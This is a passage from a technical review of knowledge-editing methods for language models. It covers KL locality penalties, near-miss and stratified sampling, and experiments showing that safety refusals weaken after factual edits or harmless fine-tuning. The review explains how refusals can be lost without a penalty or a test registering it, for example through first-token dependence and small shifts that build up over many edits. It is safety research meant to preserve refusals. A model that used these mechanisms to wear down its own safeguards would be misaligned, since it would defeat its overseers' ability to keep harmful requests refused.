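The same pattern appears in other kinds of model. Sinitsin and colleagues edited an image classifier and found that most of the damage was to images from the edited image's original class. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that answers questions about pictures. The edit changes the answer to "What brand is this computer?" from HP to Lenovo for a picture of an HP machine. After a MEND edit, the model also answered "Lenovo" when asked the same question about a Dell computer, and even about an entirely black image. The edit had evidently tied the new answer to the question's wording rather than to what the picture showed.

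Guo and colleagues use a black image to help set the scope of each edit. Their editor stores each edit with a radius and applies it only to inputs whose internal representation lies within that radius of the edit input. The radius is a weighted average of the edit input's distances to a rephrased question with the original picture, which should be in scope, and to a black image, which should not. A black image takes no effort to produce and works for any question about a picture, but it is a much easier case than a Dell computer.

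### How SERAC finds hard examples

For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues built a harder question set by automatically searching for near misses for each edit input. They used a separate language model to turn every question into a vector, or embedding, so that questions with similar meanings have similar vectors.

1. Rank the other questions by the similarity of their vectors to the edit input's.
2. Discard the 50 most similar, which may include paraphrases.
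3. Draw at random from the next 50.

One edit in this set changes the answer to "What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as?", and its out-of-scope question is the same except that it names USS Sumner (DD-333). In the easier set, an edit about the naming of a software license has an out-of-scope question about which continent Mount Whillans is on.

The table shows the share of out-of-scope answers that changed after ten simultaneous edits to a T5 model with 770 million weights.

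| Editor | Random questions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Lookup of stored edits | 5.1% | 13.2% |
| MEND | 18.7% | 25.5% |
| Editable Neural Networks | 35.4% | 45.3% |
| SERAC | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Fine-tuning gives the cleanest comparison because it uses only the edits, which are the same in both sets. The doubling must therefore come from the choice of test questions. An evaluator who tested only random questions would have missed half of the damage to near misses.

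MEND's result gives less reason to hope that better sampling will fix the problem. Mitchell and colleagues train editors on the same kinds of sample that define each task, so MEND seems to have had near misses as locality inputs on the harder set. It still changed the answers to a quarter of the near misses. Making ten edits at once may be part of the reason, since MEND also changed nearly a fifth of the answers to random questions.

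SERAC does better because its classifier only has to recognize scope, and it compares a new question with each stored edit separately. Even so, most of its mistakes on out-of-scope questions come from near misses. It correctly rejected 99.6% of random questions and 96.7% of near misses.

The drawback of discarding the top 50 is that it also removes near misses, up to 45 of the closest ones if an edit input has five paraphrases in the dataset. "Who is the UK deputy PM?" could easily rank among the 50 questions most similar to "Who is the UK PM?", and the editor would then never train on it. A smaller cutoff would keep it but might let paraphrases through.

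Embeddings can't determine whether a claim falls within an edit's scope, because they only measure resemblance. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a single vector may hardly distinguish a claim of 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States from a claim of 111,000. On a fact-checking task with many such quantities, edits changed 24.7% of out-of-scope verdicts with embeddings, but only 7.4% with a classifier that processed the edit and the new claim together. The same kind of classifier could select near misses, but it has to process every pair of texts, whereas an embedding model processes each text only once.

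### Training on random and similar facts

Gangadhar and Stratos measured what random facts add to ordinary fine-tuning. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. For each edit, they added 15 versions of its prompt that began with random words, which they count as paraphrases. They also added 20 random facts per edit from the dataset's training split, excluding any that appeared in the test, which brought the total to 360,000 training examples. They computed the loss only on the answer in each example.

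All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns give the share of prompts for which the edit target is more likely than the old answer. The third gives specificity, CounterFact's score for neighboring facts.

| Training data | Edit inputs | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-J) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Edits | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Edits and paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
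| Edits, paraphrases and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| The same, training only layers 3–5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 |

Using random facts raised the score on neighboring facts by 34 points and barely reduced performance on the edits. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only three early layers, the score on neighboring facts rose by 26 points, from 54.2 to 80.2, close to the original model's score.

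These random facts all came from CounterFact, so they had the same short form as the test prompts and probably covered many of the same relations, such as where a company is based or what language a person speaks. The training data contained 200,000 of them, so a fact chosen at random for one edit was often closely related to the fact changed in another. The result shows that random facts protect other facts of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about more distant behavior.

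For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with the 15 whose embeddings were closest to the edit's. The score on neighboring facts was 69.0, compared with 40.4 for ordinary fine-tuning and 78.1 before editing. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning also includes the effect of the paraphrases and of limiting the loss to the answer. They report that similar facts helped more than random ones here, but give no figures for random facts. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning being more sensitive to the choice of examples when there are few of them. Fifteen random facts would seldom include one similar to the fact being edited.

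The benefit depends on how much damage there is to prevent. On WikiRecent, a set of 1,266 recently changed facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on neighboring facts only from 45.3 to 44.5, and the full method brought it to 45.8. Extra facts also barely helped an editor that acts only when it recognizes the subject of an edit, raising its score from 79.0 to 79.4.

Training on a fact can change the model's answer instead of holding it fixed. On zsRE, the original GPT-J answered 27.0% of unrelated questions correctly and the edited model answered 35.6% correctly, so at least 8.6% of its answers must have changed. The method can also teach errors. One of the two random facts that Gangadhar and Stratos print as examples places Haines Borough in Nevada, when it is in Alaska. Training on that sentence pushes the model toward a false answer, while a KL penalty on the same prompt would preserve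 the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Rare behavior in a random sample

An average penalty counts each change in proportion to how often that kind of input appears. A fall in refusal probability from 0.98 to 0.50 has a divergence of 0.60 nats. If this happens on one of 1,000 locality inputs and nothing else changes, the average rises by

0.60 / 1,000 = 0.0006 nats

KnowledgeEditor's final margin for fact-checking was 0.001 nats, which would allow this. Its margin for question answering was 0.00001 nats, which would not.

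MEND has no margin. It minimizes the sum of the divergence and 0.1 times the edit loss, so if the divergence rises by 0.0006 nats, the total still falls as long as the edit loss drops by more than 0.006. Raising the edit target's probability from 0.5 to just over 0.503 is enough to do this.

A rarer behavior may not appear in the sample at all. If it occurs in one input in 10,000, the probability that 10,000 random draws all miss it is

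(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

It takes about 30,000 draws to bring this below 5%. MEND's training, with up to 5 million draws, would include such a behavior about 500 times. More draws make the estimate of the average more accurate but don't increase the behavior's share of it, and the same 0.60-nat change now adds only 0.00006 nats to the average. Even if the model's refusal probability fell to 0.001, the average would rise by less than 0.0007 nats.

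A locality test on sampled inputs can miss rare changes. If the model's output doesn't change on any of 1,000 random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that the edit changed the output for fewer than 0.3% of the inputs in that source. For a service that receives a million similar prompts a day, 0.3% is 3,000 prompts.

Drawing more samples helps only if the behavior occurs somewhere in the source. Sampling all of FEVER or zsRE could still yield no request that calls for a refusal. OpenWebText is much broader and may well contain pages about chemical weapons, but these differ from a conversation in which a user asks for instructions and an assistant begins to reply.

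### Four ways to sample

Random sampling seldom picks inputs near the edge of the edit's scope, while near-miss sampling picks few from anywhere else. Stratified sampling divides the possible inputs into categories and draws a fixed number from each. Worst-case sampling gives the most weight to the inputs or categories on which the edited model has changed most.

| Sampling | What it protects best | What it costs |
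|---|---|---|
| Random | behavior that is common in the source | very little, but rare behavior and near misses get almost no weight |
| Near-miss | facts that resemble the edit | a similarity search for every edit, and a risk of including in-scope inputs |
| Stratified | every category on the list, however rare | choosing and filling the categories, and less weight on common inputs |
| Worst-case | whatever the edit damages most | computing the divergence on many candidates at every step, and high sensitivity to labeling errors |

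Suppose an editor uses 20 categories of equal size, one of which is harmful requests. A 0.60-nat change throughout that category adds 0.60/20 = 0.03 nats to the average. If harmful requests made up one in 10,000 of the source, the same change would add only 1/500 as much under random sampling. At MEND's weighting, an edit that adds 0.03 nats lowers the total loss only if it also produces a large gain, such as raising the edit target's probability from 0.5 to above 0.67.

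This reduces the weight of the other categories. One that made up 60% of the source but gets 5% of the sample has a twelfth of its former weight. Someone must also think of each category in advance. If the list includes harmful requests but not medical advice, for example, medical advice gets no more protection than it would from random sampling, and possibly less.

None of the methods in the first table uses a full set of categories. Gangadhar and Stratos come closest with a variant that uses stratified sampling with two categories. It gives random Wikipedia text a fixed weight of 0.1 in the loss and the edits and facts a weight of 0.9.

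Worst-case sampling in its strictest form replaces the average with the maximum. The loss then depends on a single input or category at each step, which can make training unstable. A softer version gives locality input i a weight proportional to

exp(KL_i / τ)

where a smaller τ puts more emphasis on the largest divergences. Take 1,000 inputs of which one has changed by 0.60 nats and the rest not at all. With τ = 0.1, the changed input gets 29% of the total weight, and the weighted average is 0.17 nats instead of 0.0006.

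Worst-case sampling first has to find the locality input with the highest divergence. FT+KL computes the divergence on one locality input per step, so a 100-step edit needs 100 comparisons. Checking 1,000 candidates at every step would take 100,000. An editor can reduce this computation by checking less often, or by tracking 20 categories instead of 1,000 inputs. Like every other scheme, worst-case sampling can only choose from the candidates it has, so it will find damage to refusals only if some candidates are requests that the original model refuses.

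### Format and token positions

A locality sample can cover the right subjects but protect only one way of using them. Gangadhar and Stratos found this when their edited models generated free-form text. They measured fluency by the variety of word sequences in the text, so repetitive text scores low. They measured consistency by how closely the text resembles reference texts about things that share the edited property. The edit score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages in the earlier table.

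| Training data | Edit score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-J) | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Edits and paraphrases | 63.7 | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| Edits, paraphrases and random facts | 86.5 | 352.0 | 5.2 |
| The same, with Wikipedia text | 84.8 | 609.2 | 29.2 |

Adding random facts greatly improved the edit score but made the model's writing far more repetitive. Every example trained the model to complete a sentence with a short answer, and none trained it to keep writing afterward. Wikipedia text, which trains the model to write longer passages, restored most of the lost fluency and brought consistency to within 0.2 points of its original level, but lowered the edit score by 1.7 points.

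Wang, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call SAUL*, restored fluency without new data by appending a random fact from the same source to each edit sentence. They trained the model on the edit target and the whole appended sentence. Appending the facts, rather than using them as separate examples, raised fluency on CounterFact from 379.0 to 600.7 and the edit score from 85.3 to 87.7. In one example, the edit moves the Inner Circle railway line from Melbourne to Singapore. A model trained on separate facts and paraphrases continued a sentence about the line with "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne", while the model trained on joined sentences wrote normal prose that placed the line in Singapore.

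In this comparison, the random fact now follows another sentence, and the loss covers all of the fact's words instead of only the answer. Either change could explain the improvement, but both affect only the format, since the facts came from the same source.

Methods with a KL penalty also differ in which token positions they count. Mitchell and colleagues counted every token of a Wikitext or OpenWebText passage, but only the answer tokens when the input was a question. Sinitsin and colleagues counted the tokens of the reference translation when they edited a German–English translation model. Their training cut the average drop in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality based on overlap with a reference translation, from 0.76 to 0.35 points per edit.

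Mitchell and colleagues argue that the dataset's text is suitable because the model learned from that dataset and would write similar text. They concede that sampling answers from the model itself would be more principled, though slower. Their argument is weaker for a chat model, because later training makes its replies differ from web text. A developer can instead have the original model answer each locality prompt once, save the answers, and compute the divergence over the stored replies.

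Averaging over positions also dilutes changes that matter. If the edited model differs from the original by 0.60 nats at the first token of a 300-token reply and agrees with it everywhere after that, the average over the reply is 0.002 nats. The first few tokens often determine whether the reply is a refusal. Counting only those tokens, or giving them a larger weight, avoids the dilution but removes or weakens the penalty on changes later in the reply.

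Chat models wrap each prompt in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Plain Wikipedia passages lack these markers, so a penalty computed on them never compares the edited and original models at the point where a reply starts. Wrapping the locality inputs in the model's own chat format adds this comparison with almost no extra computation.

Locality inputs in the right format are not sufficient, however. Mitchell and colleagues tested edits that change a small chatbot's opinion on one topic, such as vaccines, and used prompts about all other topics as the out-of-scope inputs. MEND's edits produced an average KL divergence of 2.149 on those prompts, and their success on the edited topics was about chance. SERAC succeeded on 99.1% of the edits with no divergence, because it sent prompts about other topics to the unedited model.

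### True consequences labeled as out of scope

A locality input does harm if the edit should have changed its answer, because the penalty then trains the editor to preserve a mistake. For example, after the edit that makes Burnham prime minister, the answer to "Is Keir Starmer the prime minister?" should change. If the dataset lists that question as out of scope, the editor is penalized for changing the answer.

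De Cao and colleagues require only that the protected inputs differ from the edit input. Read literally, that allows paraphrases of the edit input, whose answers the same training objective may require to change. In practice, a random draw from 244,173 questions rarely picks a paraphrase, so this gap in the definition hardly matters. Near-miss sampling is much more likely to pick one, because it selects inputs that resemble the edit.

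SERAC's fact-checking data gives an example of an out-of-scope claim that in fact follows from the edit. The edit states that only 7 of the 16 teams in the AFC, one half of America's National Football League, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The claim is that fewer than half of the teams did so between 1995 and 2017. Any team that did so by 2017 is among those seven, so the total must be below half.

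The formula that Mitchell and colleagues give for this dataset has a related problem. It places a claim out of scope if the new evidence contradicts it, and in scope if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. By their own definition of scope, a contradicted claim should be in scope, because the evidence shows that it is false. The formula may have the two labels swapped. SERAC's classifier got 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims right, compared with 99.3% of the easy ones, and some of the apparent errors may be correct classifications of mislabeled claims.

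How much a wrong label matters depends on the sampling method. Suppose that "Who is the UK PM?" is mistakenly included in a set of 1,000 locality inputs, and that a successful edit changes the answer's distribution by 1.82 nats, as in the KLOD example. Under a plain average, this adds only 0.0018 nats to the penalty, so the mistake has little effect on the edit. Averaging over random inputs overlooks rare damage for the same reason. Under the worst-case weights with τ = 0.1, the mislabeled input gets more than 99.99% of the total weight, even if another input has changed by 0.60 nats. The penalty then does almost nothing except oppose the edit.

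Some evidence suggests that editing methods fail to update the consequences of an edit. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-J and then asked it questions that referred to the subject by another name, reversed the relation (such as "Which country has Andy Burnham as prime minister?"), or required one more step of inference. After edits with MEND, the model correctly answered 42.45% of the renamed questions, 11.34% of those requiring another step, and none of the reversed ones. With MEMIT, it correctly answered 47.67% of the reversed questions and 52.74% of those requiring another step.

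Both methods probably did poorly mainly because neither was trained on such questions, rather than because locality inputs were mislabeled. Fine-tuning without any locality inputs scored 8.05% on reversed questions, little better than MEND, and 1.34% on the further step, which was worse than MEND. MEND's locality inputs were also drawn at random, so they would have included few consequences of any given edit. Mitchell and colleagues note that their own test has the same gap, since it does not measure whether a model that learns that Boris Johnson is prime minister also stops calling him a private citizen.

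Better labels take work for each edit, because scope depends on more than wording. Guo and colleagues give the example of renaming a cat. The change might apply to one animal, to a breed or to the whole species. Whether a picture of another cat is in scope depends on which is meant, so a fixed similarity cutoff can't be right for all three.

Some inputs, such as the question about the deputy prime minister, have no correct label. A penalty that preserves the old answer may preserve an error, and an edit loss has no target. It is safest to leave such questions out of both samples. Consequences with a known answer can go into the in-scope sample. Mitchell and colleagues did this for SERAC's harder question set, using software to generate true-or-false and other implied questions from each edit.

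Harmful requests are much easier to label, and a developer can add them to the locality sample without checking them against each factual edit.

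## Why safety refusals can change while the penalty stays low

Several experiments have measured safety after factual edits or after fine-tuning on harmless data. They show that refusals can weaken even when nothing in the training data concerns them. None of the experiments described here compares refusal counts after the same factual edits with and without a KL penalty, so we have to use the mathematics to explain how the penalty can stay low while refusals weaken.

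### Refusals after factual edits

An early evaluation, from 2024, applied long sequences of edits to language models using a range of methods. Scores on ToxiGen and TruthfulQA worsened after only dozens of edits, though some rose after 100. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful statements about minority groups, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Neither tests refusals, so lower scores may reflect general damage. At 10,000 edits, models returned an empty string for every input, which a test that counts harmful answers would score as perfectly safe.

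Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit comes closer, because it found that large-scale editing weakened refusals themselves. But AlphaEdit has no KL penalty, so the result shows only that refusals can weaken under a method designed to keep many facts unchanged.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the BalancEdit team) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The data contained no harmful content or refusals. They trained either all the weights or only a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices that leaves the original weights frozen. They then gave each model the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and a separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe. All figures are percentages.

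| Model and training | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

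Five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20 take only 25 gradient steps, a quarter of what Mitchell and colleagues allowed for a single edit. Training Llama on another 10,000 refusals beforehand reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but training it on 100 Alpaca examples still raised them to 59.6%.

Training all the weights also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.6 points, so a test of general knowledge would have detected a problem there. It would have detected much less after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. Llama's MMLU score fell by 3.3 points and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 2.5, while unsafe answers increased sevenfold.

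Other harmless data gave mixed results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K math problems substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 and a small Gemma model, though less than training on harmful data did. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; not the SAUL team) found almost no change in safety after training Qwen2.5 with LoRA to sort news articles by topic. This agrees with the last row of the table, where the same model hardly changed after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

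Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the KL penalty. They replaced 10% of the news examples with harmful requests and compliant answers, then trained with and without a penalty on differences between the model and the original on the training examples. The columns give the percentage of unsafe answers on three collections of harmful requests.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
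|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| News only | 1.3 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| News and harmful examples | 83.7 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |

The penalty more than halved the damage on StrongREJECT, while accuracy on the news task fell only from 89.9% to 89.3%. But a tenth of the examples it was applied to were themselves harmful requests, so the experiment cannot show how much protection the news articles provided. It does show that including harmful requests is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the original model is given each training answer up to the token being predicted. Once that answer has begun to comply, that model is itself less likely to refuse, so holding the new model to the original model's predictions does little to preserve refusals.

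### An edit with two directions to choose from

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, supply the formula that connects refusals to the penalty. They treat refusing as a skill with its own distribution of prompts and ideal replies, and measure the damage as the fall in the average log-probability of those replies. If the original model already gives the ideal replies with the right probabilities, this fall equals

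average KL(original || edited) over the prompts that call for the skill

The assumption is idealized, but the formula shows that damage to refusals is a KL divergence on harmful requests. An editor that samples facts averages the KL divergence over those facts instead, which gives a different Fisher matrix.

Suppose that an edit can move the weights in only two directions, by distances a and b, and succeeds when a + b = 1. Factual answers have a sensitivity of 1 to the first direction and 0.01 to the second, and refusals have the reverse. With these sensitivities as the entries of the two Fisher matrices, the quadratic approximation gives

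KL on facts = ½(a² + 0.01b²)

KL on refusals = ½(0.01a² + b²)

If the penalty covers only facts, its minimum is at a = 0.01b, so a is about 0.01 and b is about 0.99. The table also gives the results for other samples and for an edit with no penalty, which follows its gradient equally in both directions.

| Share of refusals in the locality sample | a | b | KL on facts (nats) | KL on refusals (nats) |
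|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.490 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.480 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.398 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

A divergence of 0.49 nats is enough to lower a refusal probability from 0.98 to about 0.56, yet the facts-only penalty is just 0.005. Penalizing changes to facts nearly quadrupled the divergence on refusals compared with using no penalty. The edit has to change the model somehow, and the penalty pushes it toward changes that don't show up as damage in the sample.

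Equal weighting lowers the divergence on refusals to 0.126 nats, which would leave the refusal probability at about 0.82, but it raises the divergence on facts 25-fold to the same value. No choice of weights makes both small in this example, because the edit has only two directions available. A real model has billions of directions, and some may affect neither facts nor refusals.

The movements in a short fine-tuning run would stay close to (0.5, 0.5) and not reach the second row, because the penalty has no effect on the first step and little on the next few. Methods that account for the penalty before they change any weights, such as MEND or CrispEdit, can go much further toward (0.01, 0.99). In this example, editors that are better at minimizing a facts-only penalty disturb refusals more.

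The example assumes that the directions for facts and refusals are almost separate. A real locality sample might leave refusals unprotected in this way for four reasons, and the likely remedy depends on which one applies.

### Refusals are absent from the sample

The simplest explanation is that the sample, like FEVER or zsRE, contains no request that the original model would refuse.

The strongest evidence for this is that a few refusal examples can reverse the damage. When Guo and colleagues trained the models on 10 refusals after 100 Alpaca examples, unsafe answers fell to zero. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 refusals were enough. General ability mostly held steady, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. Ten examples are too few to teach a model which harmful requests to refuse, so the model must have kept most of what it needed. However, the refusals were used as training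 targets after the damage, so the experiment does not show that 10 locality inputs would have prevented it.

A lack of refusals in the data does not make damage to them certain. Neither the news-only data of Wang and colleagues nor the 100 Alpaca examples contained any, yet the Alpaca examples left both LoRA models slightly safer than before. If a category is missing from the data, the penalty does not register a change in it, but something else has to cause that change.

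### Refusals occur in chat format

A penalty computed on plain text never compares the original and edited models at the start of an assistant's turn, where refusals happen. If refusals change for this reason, wrapping the same text in chat markers should preserve them better, even without adding a harmful request.

The evidence here is weak because none of these experiments changes only the markers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of mostly bad advice, then asked them a standard group of open-ended questions in several formats. The raw questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers. But the study compared formats at test time, after training that involved no penalty.

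CrispEdit preserved mathematical ability using Wikipedia text, which suggests that locality text in one format can, to some extent, protect behavior in another. It would be easy to test this directly by making the same edits twice, once with the locality text in plain format and once with the same text in chat format, and counting refusals after each.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

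*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi and colleagues, describes how safety training tends to act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" may go on to help. An edit can therefore turn a refusal into compliance by changing only the prediction of the first token.

The KL divergence of a whole reply reflects this. It is the sum of the divergence at the first token and the expected divergence at later ones:

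KL(reply) = KL(first token) + Σ p(first token) · KL(rest of the reply, given that token)

Here p comes from the original model. If that model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, any divergence after a compliant opening has a weight of only 0.02. If the edit also makes those compliant replies much more detailed, a divergence of 5 nats, this adds 0.1 nats to the total. Almost all of the penalty for losing the refusal therefore has to come from the opening, which has little effect on an average over a long reply.

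Guo and colleagues examined Llama's internal state at the position where the reply starts. They used the model's output matrix to convert the state after each layer into token scores, then compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. In the safety-trained model, refusal overtook compliance in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the model no longer refused even though it still had an internal refusal signal.

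They then forced replies to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 extra safety examples. The opening of a reply largely determines whether the rest is safe, but how much depends on the model's earlier safety training.

Another of their experiments is less informative than it appears. They copied the final layer's state at the first answer position from the undamaged model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. Only a normalization and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it nearly copies the output, and the figure was almost certain to be high wherever in the network the damage began.

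Wang and colleagues listed the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most in replies to harmful requests, starting with "I" and "'m". They then took the version of Qwen2.5 without safety training and added 5 to the logits of those tokens at every step. Unsafe answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the logits of 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the listed tokens entirely raised the rate only to 41.5%.

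This shows that a few words account for much of the behavior, but not that they matter most at the start, because the change applied throughout the reply. The evidence about the start comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked the tokens' logits during fine-tuning and found that they fell sharply at each of the first four answer positions. They did not report later positions for comparison. Even so, this result and the forced openings together give this explanation the most direct support of the four.

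### Small shifts accumulate until the answer flips

Each edit in a long series may change refusals too little for a test to detect. Suppose that a model refuses a request with probability 0.98, a log-odds of 3.89, and that every edit lowers the log-odds by 0.04. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it still refuses after 97 edits but complies after the 98th.

In this example, the KL divergence between the models just before and just after each edit is at most 0.0002 nats, and the 98 divergences add up to about 0.01 nats. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 0.61 nats, about 60 times that sum. A penalty that uses the latest model as its reference would therefore miss nearly all of the change, even if its sample included this request. RLEdit avoids this by always comparing with the original model.

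The LoRA results fit this explanation. Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of requests after 100 examples and to 44.8% after 5,000. The results for training all the weights don't fit it, because 25 steps did as much damage as 1,250. Accumulation over a long run can weaken refusals, but a short run can weaken them too.

Springer and colleagues offer a reason why damage might start slowly and then grow fast. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H for its matrix of second derivatives. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

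−t g + ½t² Hg

Suppose g has no component in the directions that refusals are sensitive to. The first term is then harmless, but Hg may still have a component c in those directions, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The movement in those directions is ½ct². The divergence grows with the square of this movement, so it is proportional to t⁴, and training twice as long multiplies it by 16. With c = 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1, the divergence is about 0.001 nats at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2.

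The fourth power applies only early in training, and only if the gradient starts with almost no component along the refusal directions. The paper's experiments test other parts of the theory, specifically whether the model's safety depends on a few directions and whether movement along them is associated with harmful answers.

The sensitivities can change as well. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals had risen 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of Llama's last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. If the rise reflects a real change in sensitivity, the same weight change would cause 11 times the divergence, and a Fisher matrix computed before the edits would greatly underestimate the damage.

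Part of the increase may be a result of the falling refusal probability, not a cause of it. Guo and colleagues computed this matrix from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which is small when the model is almost certain to refuse. For a single refusal token with probability p, the gradient at the output has size 1 − p. As p falls from 0.98 to 0.50, the square of this size rises 625-fold, even if nothing else about the model has changed.

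### Shared weights matter more than distance in topic

A penalty can protect behavior that doesn't resemble its sample if both use the same weights, though the four explanations may suggest otherwise. The two-direction example also depends on the assumption that refusals and facts use different directions. If refusals had the same sensitivities as facts, 1 and 0.01, the facts-only penalty would hold the divergence on refusals to 0.005 nats as well, even though harmful requests would be no closer in subject to the sampled facts.

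Overlap can also harm a behavior that shares directions with the edit but not with the locality inputs. Springer and colleagues calculate what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions out of 8 billion, those directions would receive about one eight-millionth of the squared movement, and refusals would almost never weaken. But refusals do weaken after training on harmless data, which is evidence that such training shares directions with them.

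Springer and colleagues measured this overlap by computing d′Fd, where d is the weight change from fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix computed from 100 safe replies. This quantity is twice the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence on those replies. They trained two small models on seven datasets, including dialogue summaries, mathematics problems, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice overlapped with safe behavior about as much as the openly harmful data did, and produced comparably harmful models. Summaries and mathematics overlapped much less.

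Some of the difference in scores may be due to the size of the weight change, because a dataset that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction gets four times the score. One set of 100 Alpaca examples, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, did not stand out from the harmless sets. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

Guo and colleagues tested low overlap by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Unsafe answers from Llama rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method helped less, and for the model with 10,000 extra refusals it did worse than random examples, 70.6% against 63.4%. Gradient overlap thus affects how much refusals weaken, but choosing low-overlap training data did not keep them intact.

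Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of prompts instead of gradients. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much the representations of test prompts overlapped with the directions that the training prompts occupied. When the overlap was greater, fine-tuning shifted the two sets of representations in more similar ways, at least at the last token of the prompt. Representations from before fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how harmless the answers were afterward. The training data was mostly bad advice, and judges scored the answers for harmlessness, so the finding may not carry over to refusals after factual edits.

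The overlap may also depend on where an editor changes the model. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) trained LoRAs in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1. Late layers were best for learning new facts and for learning to carry out a new behavioral rule. Middle layers were best for learning when the rule did not apply. FT+KL edits the last three blocks of GPT-style models, which would put its changes near weights that control behavior, although the paper did not test refusals.

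How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning also depends on its original training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned several initially safe models on GSM8K, the same mathematics problems that weakened refusals in the *RefusalGuard* experiments. Models that had been trained for safety only through instruction tuning became less safe by varying amounts, while those also trained on safety data during pretraining gave only marginally more unsafe answers than before.

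## Adding refusals to what the constraint protects

A developer who wants a model to keep its refusals while it learns something else has four main options. They differ in what they add to the loss and in the data they need.

| Option | Term added to the loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on harmful prompts | λ × the divergence from the original model on those prompts | harmful prompts and the original model's refusals |
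| KL penalty weighted toward safety tokens | λ × the divergence over a short list of words typical of refusals | the list, computed once from replies to harmful prompts |
| Replay of safety examples | the negative log-probability of a safe reply | prompts paired with safe replies |
| KL penalty on the training examples | λ × the divergence on the examples the model is learning | nothing extra |

Replay trains the model toward a fixed reply, so it can make the model refuse more often than it originally did. A KL penalty only holds the model to its original behavior. If the original model answers a harmful request, a penalty computed on that request helps preserve the answer.

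Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of examples rather than from editing single facts. Many of the experiments also train on harmful data, which works against refusals much more directly than correcting a fact about a prime minister does. These are severe tests, so their results don't show how much protection a factual edit needs.

### A penalty on the training examples alone

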